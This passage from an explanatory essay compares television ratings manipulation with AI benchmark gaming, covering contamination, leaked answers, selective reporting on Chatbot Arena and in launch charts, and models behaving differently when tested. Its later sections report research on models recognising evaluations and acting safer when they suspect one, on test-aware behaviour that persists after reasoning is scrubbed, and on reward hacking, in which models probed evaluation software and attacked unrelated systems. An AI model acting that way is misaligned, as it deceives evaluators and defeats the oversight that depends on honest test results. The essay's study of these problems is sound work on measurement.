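or 6.7 percentage points. A gap smaller than about 13 points could easily be luck. A model could therefore gain ten points from its developer's access and still pass the check.

The publicly released o3 solved about 10% of the problems when Epoch AI tested it in April 2025. This doesn't settle the matter either, because the released model differed from the one OpenAI had tested in December, OpenAI had probably allowed more computing time, and the two tests used different selections of problems.

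### Questions in the training data

Contamination means that a model's training data included test questions or answers. It often happens by accident, because developers collect training data from the web and many benchmarks are public. But a benchmark being public does not prove that a model was trained on it, just as a leaked panel address does not prove that anyone bribed the household.

*Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (Yang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) sets out four conditions for exposure in training. The task must be public, its solution must be public, someone must be able to connect the two, and both must have been available before the developer finished collecting the training data. The researchers applied these conditions to nine set-ups on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which tests models that carry out tasks with software tools. Eight met the first three conditions.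 The fourth was unknown for all nine, because the date when data collection ended varies by model and developers often don't publish it.

Even a model that meets all four conditions may not have learned the answers, so researchers also look for signs of memorization in its behavior. One way is to ask for something the model would be unlikely to know without having seen the solution. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real bugs from public software projects, each with the fix that programmers accepted. Earlier researchers gave models only a bug's description and asked which file needed changing. The models did much better on the benchmark's bugs than on bugs from other projects. Memorization might explain the gap, but people had also chosen the benchmark's tasks for their clear descriptions, which make the file easier to guess.

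Yang and colleagues tried to separate these explanations by pairing each benchmark task with a similar fault that was not in the benchmark. Both came from the same project, and programmers had fixed them within a year of each other. Their descriptions differed by at most 200 words, and their fixes by at most one changed file. The researchers made 199 pairs before looking at any model's answers.

They then discarded 98 pairs because one or both descriptions gave away the file's name. Such clues appeared in 32% of the benchmark descriptions and 29% of the others, so filtering only the benchmark side would have biased the comparison. They dropped one more pair because both descriptions concerned the same fault, which left 100 pairs.

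Each model could name up to three files. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, included the right file for 71% of the benchmark tasks and 61% of the comparison faults, a gap of 10 points (95% interval −3 to +23). DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a Chinese model, did so for 64% and 57%, with an interval for the gap of −7 to +21. Both intervals include zero and extend above 20 points, so the results are compatible with either no difference or a large one.

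More pairs would help, but the benchmark may be too small to provide enough. An interval 26 points wide implies a standard error of about 6.6 points. An 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 10 points would require a standard error of about 3.6 points, and therefore roughly 340 pairs. If half the pairs again revealed the file name, all 500 tasks would yield only about 250 usable pairs.

Even a gap of zero would not have ruled out that the models were trained on the benchmark tasks, because the comparison faults were also public and may have appeared in the training data just as often. The test can detect only an advantage on the benchmark beyond any advantage on the comparison faults. A clear gap could still come from differences in clarity that the matching missed.

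In a second test, Yang and colleagues named the file and asked the models to write the fix. Software searched the answers for exact copies of distinctive lines from the accepted solution and reported matches in 3 of 168. Two of the researchers read a selection of the answers and judged that five reproduced the solution. The software had caught only one of these five, and its other two matches were false alarms. The researchers concluded that the software could not measure memorisation, and drew no conclusion about how common memorisation was.

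### Answers in the harness

A harness can leak answers to a model that never saw them in training. Someone might include a test task among the worked examples in the instructions, or leave the expected output in a file that the model can open. This kind of leak is the easiest to prove, because an investigator can read the code and the model's instructions. The investigator has to examine the exact version that produced the score, since later versions may not have the fault.

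Yang and colleagues confirmed leaks of this kind in four of the nine set-ups. Three were still present in the versions of AssistantBench, SciCode and TAU-bench Airline that they examined, and the fourth was in an older version of USACO. They confirmed no case of a model looking up the answers during a test, although seven of the set-ups left that possibility open.

The researchers made 27 assessments, one for each of these three routes in each set-up, and never rated a route as closed, partly because their rule allowed that rating only with complete evidence that nothing could get through. The judgments were also difficult. Before discussing their disagreements, the two raters agreed for only four of the nine set-ups on whether there was a confirmed incident.

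### Why OpenAI gave up SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI produced SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having programmers filter an older benchmark for clear tasks and fair tests. In February 2026, it announced that it would no longer report scores on the benchmark. It advised other developers to stop too and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro.

Contamination was one reason. OpenAI had prompted its own GPT-5.2 and models from Anthropic and Google about the tasks, and each reproduced the accepted fix or specific wording from the task description in some cases. This is stronger evidence than a gap between two averages, since a model is unlikely to produce someone else's exact code by chance. It shows that the models had been exposed to those tasks, but not how much this raised their scores.

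The other reason was faulty tests. OpenAI examined 138 tasks that its models often failed and found that at least 59% had tests that would reject working solutions, for example because they required a function name not given in the task. That is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. A model that had not been trained on the answers would be unlikely to score much above 84% unless it guessed such details, but one that had memorized the accepted fixes could pass the faulty tests too. Near the top of the scale, a higher score might therefore reflect better memory as much as better programming.

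OpenAI competes on these rankings, so it is not a neutral judge of when to abandon one, but anyone can inspect the tasks it criticised. When a benchmark is dropped, scores on its replacement cannot be compared with the old ones. Developers may also be tempted to drop a test when a rival is ahead.

### Replacing, hiding and marking

Ratings companies limit the damage from a leak by rotating the panel. If a company replaces a fraction q of its homes each month, chosen at random, the share of a leaked list that is still valid after t months is

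(1 − q)^t.

If 2% of the panel is replaced each month, 78% of a leaked address list is still accurate after a year, compared with 28% if 10% is replaced each month. Faster rotation works well against a single leak like the Italian one, but does little against an employee who keeps selling new addresses. It also costs more, and new families need time to get used to the handset.

Benchmark operators can replace their tasks in the same way, and they have an advantage over ratings companies because a question written after a model was trained cannot have been in its training data, even if someone leaks it later. But new questions make scores harder to compare over time. If a model scores 60% in spring and its successor scores 55% on new questions in autumn, the new questions may be harder. The operator can check by testing the older model on them too, as long as its developer still offers it.

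With a private test set, evaluators don't have to keep writing new questions, but the set's privacy is limited. Many leading models run only on their developers' computers, so the evaluator has to send the questions there. A developer that stores them could write its own answers and train the next model on both. The evaluator can ask for a contract that forbids storage, or run the test inside a system that neither side can inspect alone. Without such protection, a private set is most trustworthy the first time someone uses it.

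A marker string is a long random code placed in a benchmark's files so that developers can recognise the files and remove them from the training data. This relies on cooperation, because developers who want to cheat can delete the code and keep the questions. If a model can complete the code from its first few characters, it has almost certainly trained on text that contained it. But that text may have been a discussion of the benchmark instead of the test itself, and a model that can't complete the code may have learned from copies that left it out.

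Ratings companies could use a similar trick to catch an employee who sells panel addresses. They could add a different combination of decoy homes to each employee's list and see which decoys a channel approached. Ten decoys are enough to tell 1,024 lists apart, since each decoy can be either on a list or off it, but a careful seller would make the list harder to identify by passing on only some of the addresses. The method would not work if the seller leaked only postal codes.

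This secrecy makes it harder to find honest mistakes. OpenAI could identify the faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified because it had the tasks, and others could check its criticism because the tasks were public. In a private benchmark, the same faults might distort the ranking for years. The broadcasters in Assam had a similar problem, since they could ask whether their panel had been compromised but could not inspect the panel themselves.

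One compromise is to keep questions secret while they are in use and publish them once they are replaced. Before the test, the operator can publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the questions, a short code that would change if anyone altered a single character. Outsiders can later confirm that the published questions are the ones the models received, and look for errors in them. The fingerprint doesn't show who saw the questions beforehand.

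## Choosing which views and which results are counted

Broadcasters and AI developers can raise their numbers by changing which views or results are counted, without identifying any panel homes or seeing the test questions. The individual measurements may all be accurate, so an investigation of the panel or the training data would find nothing wrong.

### Bad nights and missing channels

The simplest way to raise an average is to drop the low figures. American networks sell advertising during their evening news partly on the basis of its average audience, and Nielsen's software groups broadcasts by the titles that networks submit. In July 2017 the Wall Street Journal reported that NBC had submitted the edition for the Friday before a holiday weekend as "NBC Nitely News". The software treated it as a separate programme and left its audience out of the average for "NBC Nightly News". NBC had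 done this more than a dozen times that season, and ABC and CBS had misspelled titles too.

Suppose the news has 8 million viewers on four nights and 6.5 million on Friday. Leaving out Friday raises the weekly average from 7.7 million to 8 million, a gain of 4%. NBC called retitling standard practice when something disrupts the schedule, and there is a reasonable case for leaving out an edition that many stations replaced with sport. But each network chose its own exceptions, and a rule that dropped the same holidays for every network would have dealt with disrupted schedules just as well.

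Indian channels can leave the count by switching off their watermarks, because BARC India's meters have no other way to recognise them. Several English-language news channels did this in May 2017 in a dispute over Republic TV, which had just launched. They accused Republic of appearing at several positions in cable companies' channel lists, so that people flipping through came across it more than once. They wanted BARC India to withhold Republic's figures, but it published them.

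Switching off the watermark hurts the ratings body because its customers pay for comparisons between channels. If four of five news channels with equal audiences leave, the fifth has 100% of the measured news audience, though nobody has changed what they watch. The tactic is expensive because a channel without ratings has little audience data to show advertisers, and the channels that tried it returned within weeks.

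### Viewing that nobody chose

A landing page, the default channel on a set-top box, has much the same effect as an extra place in the channel list. TRAI took that view in June 2017 and told broadcasters to avoid the practice, according to Agency Reporter. TRAI's *Direction to broadcasters and distributors of television channels* (2018) explains that the meter starts recording the default channel at once, while the viewer is still looking through the menu for something else. One respondent to TRAI's consultation cited a study in which this search took 43 seconds on average. If a clock minute begins just as the box comes on, the landing channel is on for 43 seconds and the channel the viewer wanted for 17, and BARC India's rule credits the whole minute to the landing channel.

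A minute here and there can matter a great deal to a small channel. Suppose a channel buys the landing page on networks that serve 30% of homes, everyone in those homes switches on twice a day, and each time the channel gets one minute. Its all-day rating rises by

0.30 × 2 / 1,440 ≈ 0.042%.

A channel with a rating of 0.05% would go up to about 0.09%. To get the same increase by bribing panel homes, it would need about 18 of them to keep the channel on day and night. The same gain of 0.042 points would matter little to a channel with a 10% rating, unless a rival was very close behind.

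Convergence Now's *BARC’s New TV Ratings Policy 2026* explains that channels often pay cable and satellite companies for the position because it quickly increases the number of people they reach. The position is also useful as ordinary advertising, since some people who land on a channel will like it and stay. TRAI accepted this and objected only to the effect on ratings.

### Trying to filter the landing page

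BARC India told TRAI that its system couldn't distinguish landing-page viewing from other viewing, because a channel's watermark is the same wherever the channel appears. It knew of no ratings service anywhere that detected and removed landing pages. TRAI considered discarding the start of every viewing session, but that would also delete viewing people had chosen. It also asked about making set-top boxes open on the last channel watched, but only two of the 60 distributors that gave details did this, and some said they would need new equipment. In December 2018, TRAI therefore ordered broadcasters and distributors to keep rated channels off landing pages.

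BARC India had meanwhile been treating jumps in viewership from landing pages as outliers to reduce their effect, according to BestMediaInfo's *Why doesn't BARC want to filter out the landing page outliers?* In May 2019 a telecoms tribunal struck down TRAI's order, and BARC India dropped its correction, although the tribunal hadn't asked it to. BARC India's position was that broadcasters and distributors would have to solve the problem themselves, for instance by putting a version of the channel without a watermark on the landing page, according to Sharma's *Will continue to measure viewership of landing page, says BARC India*.

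The order of the English news channels changed immediately. In a letter to BARC India, one broadcaster complained of "a sudden and abrupt gyration to the pecking order", according to exchange4media's *TV channels take up TDSAT landing page order issue with BARC*. Exchange4media's *Who gains or loses from BARC’s outlier policy?* (2019) reports that channels that had lost ground attacked the decision. In 2020 BARC India began filtering again, with new software.

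The Ministry of Information & Broadcasting's *TV Ratings Policy 2026* (2026) made it compulsory in March 2026 for ratings agencies to exclude viewing that arises from a landing page. Broadcasters must tell the agency when they have such a placement, but they may still buy one as marketing.

MediaNews4U's *BARC Sets New Rules to Strip Landing Page Views from TV Ratings* (2026) describes the method BARC India published in May. The method excludes the landing page channel's first automatic appearance in a session but counts viewing if the person later returns to the channel, chooses it, or carries on watching it later in the session. The last condition is harder to apply because the meter can't distinguish someone who has decided to stay from someone who has switched on the set and left the room.

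The watermark still doesn't identify landing pages, so BARC India relies on broadcasters to declare them. By 8 p.m. each Thursday, broadcasters must list their placements for the week starting on Saturday, including the distributor, area and time slots. A broadcaster that doesn't declare a placement could keep the extra viewing in its ratings. But landing pages are much harder to hide than bribes, because a rival can see one by switching on a set-top box in the right town.

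A cable industry federation and the cable company DEN Networks challenged the exclusion, and on 22 May the Kerala High Court temporarily barred the government from applying it. The ministry replied that it was restricting only what counted as viewing and that landing pages remained legal, according to exchange4media's *MIB tells Kerala HC landing pages distort TV ratings* (2026). The court lifted its order on 24 July, reasoning in *All India Digital Cable Federation & Another vs Union of India* (2026) that nobody has a right to a particular method of calculating ratings, and that a right to do business doesn't include a right to make profits in a preferred way. The federation withdrew its case within days, exchange4media reported. BARC India's ratings have been suspended since July, so advertisers have had little chance to see what difference the exclusion makes.

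### Facebook's average viewing time

Facebook inflated its average viewing time for videos by leaving short views out of the count, whereas landing pages inflate a count by adding unwanted views. In September 2016 the company disclosed that for about two years it had divided the total time people spent watching a video, including time from short views, by only the number of views that lasted at least three seconds. It should have divided by the number of people who started the video, including those who scrolled straight past.

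Take two videos that 100 people each start to play, where everyone who leaves early does so after one second:

| | Video A | Video B |
|---|---|---|
| People who leave after one second | 40 | 10 |
| People who stay, and how long they watch | 60, for 20 seconds | 90, for 14 seconds |
| Total viewing time | 1,240 seconds | 1,270 seconds |
| Correct average (total / 100) | 12.4 seconds | 12.7 seconds |
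| Facebook's average (total / people who stay) | 20.7 seconds | 14.1 seconds |

Facebook's figure for Video A is 67% too high, and slightly higher than the average among the people who stayed. Facebook's method also ranks the videos in the wrong order, because the error is larger when more people leave before three seconds. If a fraction p of those who start a video watch at least three seconds of it, Facebook's average is 1/p times the correct one.

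The advertising group Publicis told its clients that Facebook had put the overstatement at 60–80%. Advertisers who sued Facebook later alleged an error of 150–900%. By the formula, 56–63% of people stayed for three seconds if Publicis's range is right, and 10–40% did if the advertisers' range is right. Facebook videos often played automatically as people scrolled, so shares as low as 10–40% are plausible for some of them, and the two ranges could describe the same mistake in different sets of videos.

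The advertisers also alleged, citing internal documents, that Facebook had known of the problem for more than a year before disclosing it. Facebook denied this and said the figure had not affected what it charged advertisers. They could still have lost money, since an advertiser who believes people watch for 20 seconds may buy more video advertising than one who believes they watch for 12. Facebook settled in 2019 for $40 million without admitting wrongdoing, so no court decided how large the error was or when the company learned of it.

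### Private versions on Chatbot Arena

On Chatbot Arena, developers could drop bad results by testing several versions of a model privately and publishing only one. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined records of about two million contests, mostly from the site's public data, covering 243 models from 42 developers. To find private versions, which appeared under aliases, the researchers also collected 5,800 contests between January and March 2025, including models' answers about their own identity.

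Researchers found 27 private model versions from Meta in the run-up to its release of Llama 4 in April 2025, and ten from Google. They found another 16 from Meta on a separate leaderboard for images, for a total of 43. They found only one from the start-up Reka and none from a university. Developers did not have to publish the scores of versions they dropped, and the researchers concluded that only some developers knew they could test models privately.

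Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard and had complained about how rarely one of them appeared. The researchers disclosed this. Cohere's position gave it a reason to criticise the site, but also let the researchers run experiments there that most outsiders could not.

### The best of 27

Suppose that all 27 versions of a model are equally good. Their scores will still differ, because each depends on a limited number of votes. If every score has a standard error of s, the highest of N scores will on average be c × s above the truth, where c depends only on N. Scores in Singh and colleagues' experiments had 95% margins of roughly 21 points either way, which corresponds to a standard error of about 11. For normally distributed errors, this gives:

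| Versions tested | c | Average gain in points if s = 11 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 9 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 |
| 27 | 2.0 | 22 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 |

A developer with 27 equally good versions would gain about 22 points by publishing only the highest score. This is like winning 53% of contests against an equal opponent instead of 50%. The difference in quality is small, but it is enough to overtake several models where scores are close. The first few versions bring most of the gain. The researchers suggested a limit of perhaps three private versions at a time, which would cut the gain to nine points. They also wanted the site to publish every score so that readers could see how many attempts had produced the best one.

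To test the effect, the researchers entered two identical copies of a Cohere model, Aya-Vision-8B, without telling the site that they were the same. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. The standard error of the difference is about 15 points, so chance alone could easily produce a gap of 17, as the experiment was meant to show.

They then entered two versions of a larger model that Cohere had considered about equally good. The versions scored 1,059 and 1,097, and nine other models ranked between them. The 38-point gap is about 2.2 standard errors, so the site's voters probably did prefer the second version.

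In a simulation, choosing among versions of varying quality allowed a weaker family of models to outrank a stronger one whose developer submitted only one version. The size of the simulated gain is less clear, because Singh and colleagues give it as about 100 points for ten versions in one place and about 50 points for twenty in another. The two figures can't describe the same set-up, since testing more versions can't lower the expected maximum score. The smaller figure seems more realistic because it implies a standard deviation of only about 27 points between versions' scores, compared with 65 for the larger one.

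### Luck or a better model

The leaderboard's operators rejected much of the paper. They said they had not treated developers unfairly if those developers chose to submit fewer versions, and they disputed the figures on how much data open models had received. They also objected to the simulation, arguing that a developer who picks its best version has a better model, not a statistical illusion, just as the best shooter in a basketball league is better than the average player.

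This objection is partly right. Suppose the true quality of the 27 versions varies with a standard deviation of 25 points, and voting luck adds a standard error of 11. The combined spread is √(25² + 11²) ≈ 27.3 points, and the best of 27 scores will be about 2.0 times that, or 55 points, above the average. Luck accounts for 11²/(25² + 11²), or 16%, of this lead, so about nine points are luck and 46 are real. As new votes come in for the published version, its score will gradually lose the nine points and keep the 46. But those 46 points measure how well the version pleases people who vote on Chatbot Arena, and other users may want something different.

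When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, it advertised a Chatbot Arena score of 1,417 for Llama 4 Maverick, which put it in second place. Meta noted in the announcement that the score belonged to an experimental version optimised for conversation. When Chatbot Arena tested the version that people could download, it came 32nd. The site's operators said that Meta's interpretation of their policy did not match what they expected from developers. They released more than 2,000 of the contests between models for inspection and changed the policy to make results fair and reproducible.

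Meta denied training the models on test questions. Yann LeCun, its former chief AI scientist, later said in an interview quoted by Branford and Kraft that the "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. Every score in a table made this way can be accurate even though no single model produced them all.

### More contests and more data

Private versions also bring developers more questions from users, which they can use to improve their models. When Cohere went from one version to three, its share of the site's questions rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models (those whose files anyone can download) had together received 29.7%.

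One reason was that the site did not show all models equally often. The researchers found that a single model from OpenAI or Google took part in up to 34% of a day's contests, while the highest rate for a Reka model was 3.3%. Showing some models more often is sensible, because a new model needs votes quickly, and the site had once proposed favouring models whose scores were still uncertain. According to the researchers, the actual rates often didn't follow that proposal.

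The questions are useful because people repeat them. About 7% of the questions from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January. To see how much training on the questions could help, the researchers trained three copies of a small Cohere model that differed only in how much of their training data came from Chatbot Arena. Another AI model then judged each copy against Llama 3.1 8B on 500 difficult questions from the site.

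| Share of training data from Chatbot Arena | Wins against Llama 3.1 8B | Score on MMLU, a general knowledge test |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while general knowledge stayed about the same or fell slightly. An AI judge isn't the same as human voters, and the operators objected to treating this result as a leaderboard gain. But the increase is far too large to be sampling luck, and it came from practice on the kind of question the site's users ask, without any leaked answers.

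The site also chose which models remained in the contest. It officially listed 47 models as retired, but the researchers found that 205 had almost stopped appearing. This happened to 80% of proprietary models and 88–89% of open ones, a smaller gap than in the number of contests. Retirement can still distort the ranking if users' questions change. In a simulation with four models, the researchers moved most of the contests from one type of task to another halfway through. When they removed one model before the change, its score still reflected the old tasks, and the four models ranked in a different order than when it stayed.

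### Choices behind a launch chart

Developers make similar choices when they run ordinary benchmarks themselves. When OpenAI launched GPT-4.1 in April 2025, it reported 54.6% on SWE-bench Verified after leaving out 23 of the 500 tasks, which it said could not run on its systems. It added that the score would be 52.1% if those tasks counted as failures. Readers could therefore choose between the two scores, but a chart usually has room for only one.

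The harness can matter as much as the choice of tasks. In February 2026 Anthropic reported an experiment on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests how well models use the command line. Changing only the limits on memory and processing power moved the score by six percentage points. With tight limits, some runs crashed for reasons unrelated to the quality of the model's work. Six points can be more than the gap between leading models, so two developers can run the benchmark honestly and still disagree about which model is ahead.

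A developer can also give its own model more attempts than a competitor's. When xAI launched Grok 3 in February 2025, its chart for a mathematics competition included Grok 3 scores based on the most common of 64 answers. The chart showed only a single-answer score for OpenAI's o3-mini-high, which was higher than Grok 3's single-answer score. Taking the most common answer raises a model's score a great deal when its mistakes vary. If the model gives the right answer to a question 40% of the time and no particular wrong answer more than 10% of the time, the right one will almost always be the most common of 64. An xAI co-founder replied that OpenAI had published similarly misleading charts, although those compared OpenAI's own models.

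Even a developer trying to be fair has difficulty reporting rivals' scores fairly. It can use the score a rival published, which probably came from a different test harness, or run the test itself, knowing less than the rival does about how to get the best results from the model. Anthropic's launch table for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 gave both kinds of score for some competitors on Terminal-Bench 2.0.

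Finally, the developer decides which benchmarks to show. If it tests its model and an equally good rival on 20 benchmarks, its model should come out ahead on about ten by luck, and a chart of only those ten would show its model winning every time.

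## Behaving differently while being measured

A measurement that counts every result can still mislead if a station or a model behaves differently while being measured. Local television stations in the United States did this openly for decades because they knew which weeks would be measured.

### Contests in the measured weeks

Nielsen and its rival Arbitron surveyed most local markets only during the sweeps, four periods of about four weeks each in February, May, July and November. Stations filled these weeks with contests, sensational news series and special promotions, a practice the trade called hypoing. In 1987, critics considered hypoing chronic and increasing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boosting Audiences*. Advertisers were then spending about $10 billion a year on local television.

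Stations sold advertising on their latest ratings "book" until the next one came out, so a few good weeks could raise advertising revenue for months. In an account of the local ratings business, Zornow notes that a station that did badly in May might be stuck with weak figures until the November results.

Suppose a station normally has 100,000 viewers and uses contests to reach 120,000 in all sixteen sweeps weeks. Its true average for the year is

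(16 × 120,000 + 36 × 100,000) / 52 ≈ 106,000,

but advertisers see 120,000, which is 13% too high. The example is invented, but the problem was real. In the large markets where meters ran all year, sweeps ratings were not very similar to those of other months, according to Zornow.

In January 1990 KCAL, a Disney-owned station in Los Angeles, announced a giveaway whose prizes included a car and a diamond ring. To enter, people had to watch its programmes between 6 and 8 p.m. and collect a full week of clues. The four-week contest ran alongside the February sweeps. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Disney's Channel 9 Goes Giveaway Route to Boost Ratings* (1990), KCAL's executives conceded that the contest broke the rules of both ratings services but said they would go ahead.

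The ratings services mostly responded by warning advertisers. Under the Nielsen guidelines quoted in Next TV's *WFSB Contest Angers Competition*, a station whose contest required viewing would at least get a note in the ratings book about its "special promotional activity". The note left the rating unchanged, so advertisers had to guess how much of it to disregard. Nielsen could also delete a station's ratings, but rarely did so over a contest. It did drop KZTV in Corpus Christi, Texas, after the station used the words "Nielsen Ratings" and "TV Viewing Diary" in promotions during the November sweeps. Those words would have meant most to the few families keeping Nielsen diaries, so the station was in effect addressing the sample instead of the public.

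US regulators disapproved of hypoing but did little to stop it. In 1965 the Federal Trade Commission issued guidelines on deceptive claims about audience size, which advised broadcasters not to run contests or unusual promotions designed to raise their audience only during a survey. The Federal Communications Commission, which licenses stations, has a *broadcast contests* rule that requires a station to disclose a contest's main terms to the audience, but a station could do that and still time every contest for the sweeps.

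Continuous metering removes most of the incentive. If Nielsen had measured the station in the example all year, it would have published the true average of 106,000, and the station would have earned from its contests only what the extra viewers were worth. But Nielsen switched to meters slowly, starting with the largest markets and using diaries in smaller ones until 2018. *About The May Sweeps* (2016), a post on the television weatherman Geoff Fox's website, describes stations still promoting themselves breathlessly that May.

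A measurement made at a known time describes behaviour at that time. It is a good guide to behaviour at other times only if the people being measured have no reason to act differently, or no way to.

### When nobody means to mislead

Measuring panel families continuously doesn't remove the meter's effect on them, because they still know it is there. A father might put on the news more often because he feels that someone is taking note, and a teenager might skip a programme to avoid pressing the button. These reactions don't depend on anything a broadcaster does. Social scientists call them the Hawthorne effect, after a factory near Chicago where researchers studied workers in the 1920s and 1930s.

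The effect is hard to measure because the ratings company usually can't see what a family watched before the meter arrived. Where a set-top box already reports viewing, researchers could compare a home's viewing before and after it joined the panel. Otherwise the company can only check whether viewing in new homes changes as families get used to the meter.

If families change their viewing habits when they first join a ratings panel, replacing homes faster means that more of the panel is behaving unusually at any time. Suppose families take two months to return to normal. If the company replaces 2% of its panel each month, about 4% of homes are still adjusting at any time. If it replaces 10% a month to limit the damage from leaked addresses, the figure is 19%.

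### Whether models can recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. In an early example from 2024, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus was searching a long text when it suggested that one passage had been "inserted as a joke or to test if I was paying attention". Researchers have since looked for evaluation awareness by questioning models, reading their written reasoning and examining their internal activity.

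*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) collected 746 records of AI models at work, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked 12 models to tell which were tests. It measured how often a model gave a randomly chosen test record a higher "test" score than a randomly chosen record from real use, so guessing would give 0.5. The models achieved between 0.76 and 0.89, and in each of three commercial families, the newest model did best.

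The models may partly be recognizing a particular AI's style. Every model that judged the records rated real conversations with Claude models as more realistic than those with OpenAI's or Google's, and differences of this kind explained about 11% of the variation in scores for real conversations. The range of 0.76 to 0.89 doesn't correct for this. Li and colleagues also tested only what models can work out when asked, not whether they consider the question unprompted or act on the answer, and had to assume that the models answered honestly.

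Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and sometimes remark there that a task looks like a test. The rate varies widely. *where we are on evaluation awareness*, a forum post, gives 10–15% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in behavioural audits, up from 1–3% for earlier models. The company Neo Research put models in fictional scenarios that threatened their goals or continued operation. According to The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, Kimi K2.6 recognised the test and adjusted its responses 60% of the time, compared with 17% for DeepSeek's V4 Pro. But in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026), which used much less dramatic tasks, 11 of 15 models stayed below 5% in every condition, though Kimi K2.6 did not.

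The rate also depends on how the answers are marked. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) used an AI judge to mark 3,000 answers to an honesty test from each of six open models. The judge marked each answer from 0, for no sign of awareness, to 3, and chose the lower mark when in doubt. Depending on the model, between 0.2% and 6.1% of answers scored above zero. The answers were then marked again on a scale from 0 to 100. For the fully trained versions of OLMo 3, a family of models whose developers publish the intermediate stages of training, the share above zero rose from about 3–6% to 57–67%, and most of those marks were near the top of the scale. Rates of stated awareness from different studies are therefore hardly comparable.

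Heidari and colleagues also measured how the models' internal activity differed between prompts that suggested real use and prompts that suggested a test. They averaged the difference over 16 pairs of otherwise identical prompts from *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed* (2025), by Hua, Qin and colleagues. In all six models, this difference helped separate benchmark questions from real users' questions, with a success rate above 0.7 at the best layer of the network. Some of that may reflect topic or length, since people don't usually ask chatbots benchmark questions. The difference was almost useless for predicting when a model would mention a test. Its correlation with such mentions stayed below 0.19, and in four of the six models a random direction in the network did at least as well.

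### Whether recognition changes behaviour

A model can recognise a test and carry on as usual. Suppose it refuses harmful requests at a rate g when it suspects a test and at a rate b when it doesn't. It suspects a test in a fraction h of real tests and, mistakenly, in a fraction f of ordinary conversations. Its refusal rate in tests then exceeds its rate in ordinary use by

(h − f)(g − b).

A station with a calendar always knows when it is being measured (h = 1) and never thinks it is when it isn't (f = 0), so the full difference in its behaviour shows up in the ratings. For the best model in Li and colleagues' study, h would be about 0.8 and f about 0.2, if its scores follow bell curves and it is as suspicious unprompted as when asked. If such a model refused 90% of harmful requests when suspicious and 50% otherwise, it would refuse 82% in tests and 58% in ordinary use.

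The size of g − b is much less certain than the size of h − f. The obvious experiment is to suppress a model's awareness of being tested and see what changes. Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*. When its researchers weakened internal features associated with fake or suspicious content, the model mentioned tests less often and misbehaved more. This suggests that it had been behaving well partly because it suspected a test.

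*Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (Feng, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to be careful with that interpretation. The team found the neurons whose activity changed most when a model wrote that it was being tested, and held 5,000 of them at their usual level for other text. The rate at which models said they were being tested fell to 1.4% or less, from 12.6% to 51.8% depending on the model and test. Refusals of harmful requests also fell in QwQ-32B, an open Chinese model.

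But refusals also fell in conversations where QwQ-32B didn't mention a test either with or without the intervention. In those conversations, holding 30,000 neurons fixed cut refusals from 56.5% to 46.4%, while holding random neurons fixed cut them only to 54.5%. The researchers then repeated the intervention but preserved the part of the neurons' output that directly promotes refusal, and about half of the lost refusals came back. They attributed only 4–10% of the decrease to the missing remarks about tests, with a margin of error that included zero. The remaining 39–47% might come from awareness that the model didn't state or from other changes in the network.

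The features that Anthropic weakened may similarly have supported good behaviour directly. Intervening on fewer neurons seems to separate test awareness from good behaviour better. When Feng and colleagues held only 1,000 neurons fixed, QwQ-32B mentioned tests much less often, but its refusals barely changed.

A model can also keep behaving differently in tests after mentions of testing are removed from its reasoning. Montoya, Haskins and Adams, in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, trained models to add type hints, which are labels for kinds of data in Python code, more often in settings that looked like tests. They then replaced parts of the models' reasoning until no mention of a test remained. The difference in type hints was still 7 percentage points in one model and 65 in another. This shows that monitoring a model's words can fail, but because the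 models were deliberately trained to behave this way, it does not show that such failures are common.

Awareness of being tested doesn't always make a model look safer. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* warns that a model may help with a harmful request more readily if it sees no real consequences, which would make g − b negative. Heidari and colleagues call the evidence on changes in behaviour mixed. They also mention an outside evaluator that declined to judge a leading model's alignment because the model so often said it was being tested.

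### Cheating during the test

Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the task. Unlike contamination, it happens during the test, so a model can do it on questions it has never seen. If a model can really solve a fraction p of the tasks and gets away with cheating on a fraction c of the others, its score is

p + c(1 − p).

With p = 60% and c = 10%, the model scores 64%, four points more than an equally capable model that doesn't cheat.

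The UK's AI Security Institute found cheating in all of its capability evaluations, according to its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*. CyberScoop reported that models searched the internet for solutions, probed the evaluation software and attacked unrelated systems. When a user challenged them, the models called the rule-breaking wrong less than half the time. More capable models did not cheat more, which the researchers suspected was due to differences in training. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found a weak tendency for models to exploit tasks more often when they had more room to reason. The two findings are compatible because the first compares different models and the second compares settings of the same model.

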